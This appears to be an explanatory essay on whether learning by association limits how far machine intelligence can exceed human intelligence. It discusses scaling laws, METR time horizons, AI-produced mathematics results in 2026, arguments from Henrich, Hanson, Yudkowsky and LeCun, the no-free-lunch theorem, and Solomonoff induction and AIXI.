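People have nothing like the last of these. Suppose a thousand copies of a network each practise a different task. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and a program averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so every copy learns something from all thousand tasks. Human experts, by contrast, have to put what they know into words, which is slow and leaves a lot out. However, Genewein and colleagues mention in passing that a learner who only observes somebody else's actions can't always tell what those actions caused, so recorded experience can be less useful than the learner's own.

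More input could also make a machine less likely to form deep, general ideas. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form such ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can absorb everything may have less need for them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human ideas at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

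The number of connections alone is a poor guide to ability. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, less than 3% as many, yet models of this kind store far more facts than any person remembers. If a weight is even roughly comparable to a brain connection, which it may not be, machines have so far made up for having fewer connections with more experience and speed, and they can still be given more connections.

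Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on it rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call the combined measure "effective compute". If it grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase 10 billion-fold. They stress that each estimate is uncertain and that the growth may not last.

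### Small drops in error

The argument also depends on a learner's ability growing with all this. Researchers can test part of that by measuring how well larger models predict text they haven't seen before. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The log-perplexity is the average of these errors. For example, the error is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

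Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible error, and researchers have found that it tends to fall in a regular way as computing increases. Such regularities are called scaling laws. Suppose that reducible error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Multiplying compute by 10 then multiplies the error by

10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

so it falls by about 11%. To halve the error, developers would need 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. At ten times more effective compute a year, this would take six years. According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over limited ranges, though simple ones sometimes break down.

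Small drops in error have come with enormous gains in ability, so these numbers are weaker evidence against getting superintelligence from more of the same than they look. OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On Raschka's definition, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) therefore rose only from 37% to 47%.

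An average over all tokens can hide a large improvement on the few that matter most. Most tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase or the bracket that closes a line of code, are easy for any good model. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on solving a hard problem, and a new model gives the right answer a 90% probability where the old one gave it 10%. Its error on those tokens falls by 2.20, but its average error over all tokens falls by only 0.022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

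Mistakes also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 90% of the time. But this effect alone is not enough to explain the gains. If the model's error rate per step fell by 11%, from 1% to 0.89%, its success rate would rise only from 37% to 41%. Larger gains require errors on the difficult steps to fall much faster than the average error, or models to get better at catching their own mistakes.

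The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, which matches the estimated growth in effective compute. The match doesn't prove that compute causes the growth, but it shows that ability can grow very quickly while average error falls slowly.

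METR's tasks are mostly in software, and models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Shanteau found the same pattern in human professions. A program that runs or crashes gives a learner much clearer feedback than a philosophical argument does.

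### Better algorithms

Developers can improve their models by using more data and computing power, or by finding algorithms that make better use of both. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has been the main source of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

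Log-perplexity shows part of what an emphasis on amount leaves out. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of log-perplexity with an index of general ability:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
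| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which learned to reason at length before answering, were more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. It also warns that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

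Whether this refutes the claim about amount depends on what the better algorithms do. Some just let a model learn the same things with less computing, which has the same effect as buying more computers. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it is still association learning from a different kind of experience. Reasoning before answering is the clearest problem for the claim, because it changes how a model uses the associations it already has. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher.

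Hanson's prediction that design would matter little therefore looks wrong, at least so far. This doesn't weaken the conclusion that machines can far exceed people. If greater scale and better methods both make machines more capable, developers have two ways to improve them instead of one.

It is also hard to separate the two, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

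software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by AI systems as well as by people. With the same labour and ten times the compute for experiments, progress would be 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but the general point is convincing, because researchers who can't test their ideas won't find out which of them work. Some of the credit that Kaplan gives to algorithms therefore belongs indirectly to compute.

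### Superintelligence without association

People who reject the associative view can still expect superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, began from a theory nearly opposite to the associative view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he denied that a simple principle underlies intelligence. He compared the mind to a body, in which the heart is not a tool for any one activity but is needed for all of them. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that a single process would explain everything about intelligence.

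Yudkowsky also argued against drawing conclusions about intelligence from the differences between people. A complicated organ requires many genes that work together. If an eye needed five independent genes and each occurred in only 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. The main machinery of human intelligence must therefore be nearly the same in everyone, and intelligence tests pick up small variations in it. Even if those variations came entirely from more or better association, the machinery itself might work in some other way.

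He still expected machines to have large advantages over people. Brain cells fire no more than about 200 times a second, which is very slow for a computer. Evolution keeps a change only if it is useful immediately, while a designer can plan ahead and alter several parts of a system together. Above all, an AI system with any intelligence could use it to improve its own design. On this view, superintelligence would come more from better engineering than from a larger quantity of anything.

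Since 2002, simple training methods have achieved much more than Yudkowsky's theory suggested they would. He thought early neural networks were comparable to an earthworm's brain at most. But his emphasis on design fits Kaplan's account of recent progress better than Hanson's prediction does.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same worry with a different argument. It argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, like a computer's ability to run any program. A machine that falls just short of that ability can't do many things that a full computer can. The post places language models below the threshold. For example, a model told that a nonsense word equals −1 can add 3 to it, but only because training has given it a way to handle variables. On this view, language models adapt only in ways that their training has prepared, and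 making them larger won't change that.

If this were true, superintelligence could arrive very suddenly. Developers already train models with enormous computing power, so the first one to cross the threshold might be far above human level almost at once. The evidence since then does not fit a threshold very well. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented its own notation for them, and METR's time horizons have risen steadily. A defender of the theory could answer that training had prepared Astra for this too. Even according to the post, general intelligence below the superhuman level is very hard to detect from the outside, which makes the theory hard to test.

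Expecting far-superhuman ability doesn't require believing in a threshold either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn about superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a page on the book's website, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, treats generality as a matter of degree. It compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited, avoid traffic and help to plan another town. Tolman thought his rats had learned something like Beth's map, not just a chain of turns, and a machine could be superhuman because it has better maps.

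How capable a machine becomes is also a separate question from what it tries to achieve. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* holds that general intelligence can serve any goal. Alexander hoped that a machine that learned what to want the way people do would have a mixture of ordinary desires and would not sacrifice everything to one of them. One reader replied that somebody could train such a machine on the morality of *Mein Kampf*. Neither Alexander's hope nor the reader's objection depends on whether the machine learns by association.

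## Why might the associative view imply a limit?

An association learner can link only things it has encountered. More connections and more speed would let it form links faster and keep more of them, but wouldn't give it anything new to link. Some therefore conclude that a machine that learns this way will be limited by its experience, or by the concepts it inherits from people. Others reject the idea of a general learner because they think a mind is a collection of separate skills.

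### Knowledge gathered over generations

The argument from experience starts with a claim about people that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans outdo other animals mainly because they copy each other, so useful knowledge builds up over generations. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape it, grate it, wash it and leave part of it to stand for days before they bake it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but people who rely on it can poison themselves over years. A cook could hardly work this out from her own meals, because the harm comes too late for her to link it with a missing step. A community that copies its most successful members can keep the recipe even if nobody knows why it works.

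*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on Henrich's work to argue that data limits intelligence in any kind of mind. Human brains could have learned far more 10,000 years ago than they did, but the knowledge wasn't there to learn. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing better ones. Arctic explorers starved because they didn't know how to hunt and build shelters as the Inuit did. The essay asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or see all the research papers of the next fifty years now, and implies that the papers are the better choice.

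On this view, a machine that has learned everything people know can no longer advance by copying them, so it has to advance by trial and error, as people do. A bigger network would not solve this problem, because in the usual scaling laws part of the error shrinks only with more data.

The essay goes too far in calling the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans "small to none". Macphail noted that even apes that had learned many signs never convincingly mastered sentences. The essay attributes this to apes lacking the human drive to imitate, but a drive that lets a learner absorb a whole culture is itself a big difference between learners. One reader objected that some people are much better than others at copying and reusing ideas. The author replied that even the mathematician John von Neumann, perhaps the best of all at this, made fairly small advances on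 what others knew, and did not think to put wheels on a suitcase.

The main weakness of the argument is that it ties a learner to its experience without fixing how much experience a machine can have.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Machines already have much more experience of language than any person. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, estimate that number at fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, which is over two trillion words, or more than 20,000 times the child's total. Somebody who read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, roughly one six-hundredth of such a collection.

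This gap is a weakness of machines, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. But the gap also suggests that machines could learn much more from the text they already have. If a machine learned from each word even a hundredth as efficiently as a child, it would need about 10 billion words to match a 13-year-old's command of language, and it would have 200 times that many. It is unclear how close machines can come to a child's efficiency, because children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task.

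A learner can even do better than everyone it learned from. Suppose eleven doctors each make a yes-or-no diagnosis correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A network that learned to give the majority's answer would be right about 92% of the time, because six or more doctors would rarely be wrong about the same case. But if all eleven had learned the same error at medical school, the network would learn it too.

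### Experience that a machine makes for itself

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, began with only the rules of Go and learned entirely from experience it produced by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it combined a network with a search program, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had found and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network guided a better search, which provided better moves to learn from. Within days the system had surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries.

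*Limits to Learning* treats Go as a special case. Because people invented the game, a computer can simulate it perfectly and provide almost unlimited data, which isn't true of the real world. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that machines can also practise in simulations and that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks. Models can also learn from their own best work. Training a model repeatedly on whatever it writes can make it worse, but if it uses extra computing to find better answers, those answers may be good training data for the next model.

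This depends on telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, it produces about 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones. A checker accepts all the right answers but may also let some wrong ones through:

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
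| All of them | 5% |

With a perfect checker, a model can train on correct solutions to problems it usually gets wrong, improve, and move on to harder ones. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, the model can end up learning mostly from wrong solutions. Mathematics has nearly perfect checkers, such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. No comparable checker exists for theories of economic growth. The argument from experience is therefore weak in fields with exact rules, and much stronger in fields where answers can only be tested against the outside world.

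In *Limits to Learning*, the associative view limits how fast machines can improve more than how capable they can become. The paper says that a large group of artificial agents could develop its own culture by copying what worked for other agents, and describes this as a serious danger. It casts doubt on the idea that a single machine could suddenly outsmart everyone.

### The abstraction barrier

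Hume thought the mind could only combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink the materials that experience supplies. We can imagine a golden mountain because we have seen gold and mountains, but a person blind from birth can't imagine red. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar idea about language models, which they call the abstraction barrier. These models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The hypothesis is that models can absorb and recombine these concepts but can't discover new basic ones.

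Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, bases the hypothesis on the argument that computation alone can't produce such concepts. He thinks producing them takes an agent that has experiences and connects symbols with physical reality. If he is right, a single AI system might exceed people only in speed and memory, though many systems working together might still form a superintelligence.

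Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no person in 1600 could have reached relativity from the books of the time either. Getting there took three centuries, thousands of people and instruments that could measure the speed of light. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Galileo's and Kepler's results to Newton's laws. In Rothschild's example, networks learned to predict moving objects without recovering those laws, which is some evidence that the model couldn't. Another fair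 test would be to give a million copies of the model telescopes, laboratories and 300 years to reach relativity.

It is also hard to say what counts as a new concept. *Limits to Learning* describes Einstein's theories as a recombination of Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, an existing geometry and the results of experiments on light. If that is all they were, a machine that can only recombine ideas could revolutionise physics. If Einstein added something else, defenders of the barrier need to explain what it was so that researchers can look for it in machines' work.

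### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look because machines have recently solved many problems that people could not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

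Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had achieved over the past decade. This suggests that the machines didn't mostly search through huge numbers of cases for a counterexample, which takes persistence more than ideas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in a set of papers that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing.

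The most striking result in that release took much more. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula predicts roughly how many primes are below any number x. How far the true count can differ from the prediction depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs that make the function equal zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2.

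Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of this strip, and the sliver gets thinner further up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof clears a quarter of the strip. The error in the predicted number of primes below x is then at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new limit on the error is about 10²¹, or 5% of the total. If all the zeros are at 1/2, the limit is about 10¹², or one prime in 18 billion. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also proved the 7/8 result on 20 November, with the help of internal Claude models.

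The October proof is 199 pages long, and Lean has verified it. Leech and colleagues are unsure how original it is. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving Riemann's conjecture. Even if the proof only recombines known ideas, generations of experts had missed that combination.

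Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), noticed something similar. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". These solutions also recombined existing ideas, but Sauer called them deeply creative.

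People have also learned from ideas produced by AI. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, according to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them for many other purposes.

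These results refute the view that a system trained on human writing can only repeat it. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, since neither Sauer's trick nor the proof about primes introduces a new basic concept like those of calculus. But very few mathematicians invent such a concept, so a machine could be far better at mathematics than nearly all of them without inventing one.

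### From proofs to laboratories

Success in mathematics may not carry over to the rest of science, because mathematicians can check an answer without waiting for experiments or observations. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, on a Sunday in July, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution.

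A machine might think of a new drug or physical law quickly, but someone would then have to test it. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the experiment. If new concepts have to come from experiments, machines may improve only as fast as laboratories can run them.

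Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is too pessimistic about what existing data can reveal. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from existing data, but laboratories first had to produce that data by measuring protein shapes.

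Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, takes a similar view of current systems. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, AI mostly replays knowledge that humanity has already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Mathematics and software are also the fields where answers are easiest to check.

Another advantage of the mathematical problems was that people had already chosen them. Researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and models are much worse at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Even 60% is not clearly better than guessing, because a model that chose at random would do that well about one time in 25.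 Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

A score near 50% looks more like a lack of judgement than superior judgement, although a machine with better judgement than the experts might sometimes disagree with them, and the right answers in this test are experts' opinions. One plausible reason for the low score is that researchers, like Shanteau's parole officers, get little useful feedback. They may need years to find out whether a proposal was good, and they seldom find out what would have happened if they had funded the other proposal.

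### Intelligence as many separate skills

Robin Hanson doubts that there is a single general ability that developers could expand. In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, each useful for some tasks but none fully general. He thinks having more and better modules matters much more than how they fit together. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he made a similar point about insects, whose intelligence he thinks is largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If machines are the same, no single discovery will make them superintelligent, because developers will have to improve expensive parts one after another.

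Hanson concludes only that a small project is unlikely to race ahead and take over the world. Many slow improvements could still add up to superintelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* responds to his premise much as Cannell would, saying that a general learning process may have built the brain's specialised modules.

Kelly makes a broader case. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he rejects a single scale of intelligence, and he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He also argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He even asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum.

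*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly, argues that the limits on human intelligence are mostly biological. A larger brain uses more energy and has to fit through the birth canal, and much smaller brain cells would fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along with each other, which left room for improvement at science. A data centre has none of these constraints. The essay adds that people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at most others. If skills had to be traded off against each other, people who were good at one would tend to be bad at others.

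### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who deny that a general learner is possible often appeal to mathematics, such as the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving problems is better on average than any other.

For example, a learner might see two signals, each 0 or 1, and have to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. A learner that always predicts the third signal will match the second is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. One that always predicts the opposite is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, both learners are right half the time. No rule can do better, because whatever the first two signals are, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

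Now suppose that things tend to stay the same. The sequences 000 and 111 each have a probability of 30%, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. The first learner is then right 73% of the time and the second only 27%.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out machines that are far better than people. Averaged over all possible problems, people are no better than chance either. Almost all of those problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world contains stable objects and regular laws. A learner only needs to suit the world it is in, and one learner can suit it much better than another.

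### General or merely human

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued over the same issue in December 2025. LeCun denied that human intelligence is general. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. He said brains were "extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable.

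LeCun and three colleagues replied the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't see the rest.

A rough count suggests that a brain can represent almost none of the possible ways to sort even simple pictures into two groups. A picture of 100 dots, each black or white, can take about 10³⁰ forms, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰ ways to sort these pictures. A brain with 100 trillion connections, each set to one of 32 strengths, has 2 to the power of 5 × 10¹⁴ possible settings, and each setting can sort the pictures in only one way. But nearly all of the possible sortings are arbitrary lists that nobody would have any reason to learn, so people lose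 very little by being unable to represent them.

The paper's other examples make superhuman machines seem more likely. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people in general are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much less bad. If the best human can be that far from the limit in a game people have studied for centuries, Kelly's suggestion that humans may be near the maximum is hard to believe.

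### Superhuman specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up the goal of general intelligence and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They expect specialized systems to reach this goal first, because a system that divides limited energy among an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each, and training on one task can interfere with another. They doubt that a machine that also folds laundry will ever fold proteins as well as one that only folds proteins.

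This argument is persuasive for tasks with little in common, but less so when one skill helps with another, as mathematics and programming did in some of the transfer experiments. AlphaFold is a successful specialist, but the counterexample about points in a plane came from a general model that OpenAI had not specially trained for mathematics, according to The Washington Post.

Specialisation wouldn't keep machines at the human level. Kelly observes that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a group can outdo any individual. The same could be true of mental work. A program that passed each problem to the right specialist would be superintelligent if the specialists were good enough and covered nearly every domain. It would have most trouble with a task none of them had learned, because it would first need enough experience to train a new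 specialist.

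## What limits apply to any learner?

Some limits on association learners apply to every mind. Even a machine that reasoned flawlessly couldn't know whether a particular die was loaded if it had never seen that die rolled. Other limits come from a particular way of learning, such as a memory in which new links damage old ones. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask how well an ideal learner would do with the same evidence. If it would also fail, the limit doesn't come from learning by association.

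### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, described such a learner in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, the form in which computers store text, pictures and measurements. Its hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program could describe, and it gives more weight to simple ones.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the measure of simplicity by comparing two numbers, each a thousand digits long. A one-line program can print the first, which is all 9s. The second is random, so any program that prints it must contain more or less the whole number. The length in bits of the shortest program that describes something is called its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Solomonoff's predictor starts by giving each process a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

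Intelligence tests rely on the same preference. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, but gives 58 when k is 5. The first four numbers don't rule out 58, but the formula is needlessly complicated.

Evidence can overcome the initial preference. Suppose a sequence comes either from a fair coin, which takes 10 bits to describe, or from a fixed rule, which takes 20. The coin starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the rule. But the rule predicts each symbol with certainty, while the coin gives it a probability of 1/2, so every symbol that fits the rule doubles the rule's relative weight. After ten such symbols, the two have equal weight, and the predictor gives the rule's next symbol a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4.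 After twenty, the rule has 1,024 times the weight of the coin. The full predictor weighs every computable process this way at once, and meta-learning over many tasks approximates that predictor.

### The cost of learning a process

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong this predictor can be. At each step, take the difference between the probability it gives the next symbol and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains that the expected total of these squared errors is less than about

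K ln 2 / 2

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true process, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 347, no matter how long the sequence is.

Hutter gives the short proof in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The true process is one of the predictor's hypotheses and has a weight of about 2^−K, so the predictor gives any sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability. The natural logarithm of the predictor's probability therefore falls short of that of the true probability by at most K ln 2. This total is the sum of the shortfalls on the individual symbols. The expected shortfall on each symbol is at least twice the squared error, so the squared errors add up to at most half of K ln 2.

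The squared error on a single symbol can't exceed 1, so a total of 347 would allow 347 completely wrong predictions, or nearly 1,400 that were each off by 0.5. Over a million predictions, the average squared error would be at most 0.00035, equivalent to each prediction being off by about 0.02.

The limit applies to errors in the probabilities, not to the number of wrong guesses. Even after Solomonoff's ideal predictor has learned that a coin is fair, it will guess wrong half the time. Hutter compares this predictor with one that knows the true probabilities from the start. If K is 1,000 and the informed predictor makes a million mistakes, Solomonoff's can be expected to make at most about 38,000 more, or 4%.

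This is the best possible use of data in the sense that, according to Genewein and colleagues, no other method has a lower total error on average over all computable processes, with simpler processes given more weight. A specialist can still do better on a particular process, because a learner with the right answer built in makes no errors on it, but the specialist does worse on other processes.

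Relevant experience lowers the limit on a learner's future errors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The limit on total squared error is then about 347,000. After the predictor has seen the picture once, it needs only the short instruction to repeat it, and the limit on further errors falls almost to zero. In an example of Solomonoff's, a system answers many questions about algebra and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. A process that covers both subjects has a longer description, so the system will make many new errors. Even an ideal learner can therefore benefit from far transfer only to the extent that knowing one subject shortens the description of the other.

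The limit guarantees very little for complicated processes. If the shortest description of a process filled a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the total squared error could reach 2.8 billion. Nobody knows K for English, let alone for everything a child has to learn, so we can't use the formula to calculate how close people are to the ideal. Language models are probably a long way from it, since they train on far more words than any child hears.

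### Why nobody can build the ideal predictor

To weigh every program, the predictor would have to determine what each one eventually prints. Some programs print a few symbols and then calculate forever without printing another. No general method can identify all of them, because of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

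A real computer can run many programs only for a limited time and must use the results it has by then. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a standard version of the predictor, estimates made this way eventually settle on the right values. But the computer can't generally tell how close its current estimate is.

A similar trick limits every computable predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg takes any such predictor and constructs a sequence by always choosing the symbol that it doesn't predict. For example, a predictor that expects the last symbol to repeat is always wrong on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore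 be about that complex itself, so no short algorithm can learn everything, even with unlimited time and data.

This counts against the hope that a simple associative rule could master every problem by itself. It matters less for a machine that has already used such a rule to learn trillions of weights from varied experience, because that machine is no longer simple. Most natural processes also aren't designed to defeat a particular predictor, though an opponent with an exact copy of the machine could design one to do so.

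### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

A learner that acts must choose actions as well as make predictions. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, does both. It gives every computable environment a starting weight of 2^−K, adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all the futures it considers possible. It needs no separate drive to explore, because it will try something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to lead to enough reward later.

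The Legg–Hutter measure uses the same weights to score any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every computable environment in which total reward stays between 0 and 1. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score.

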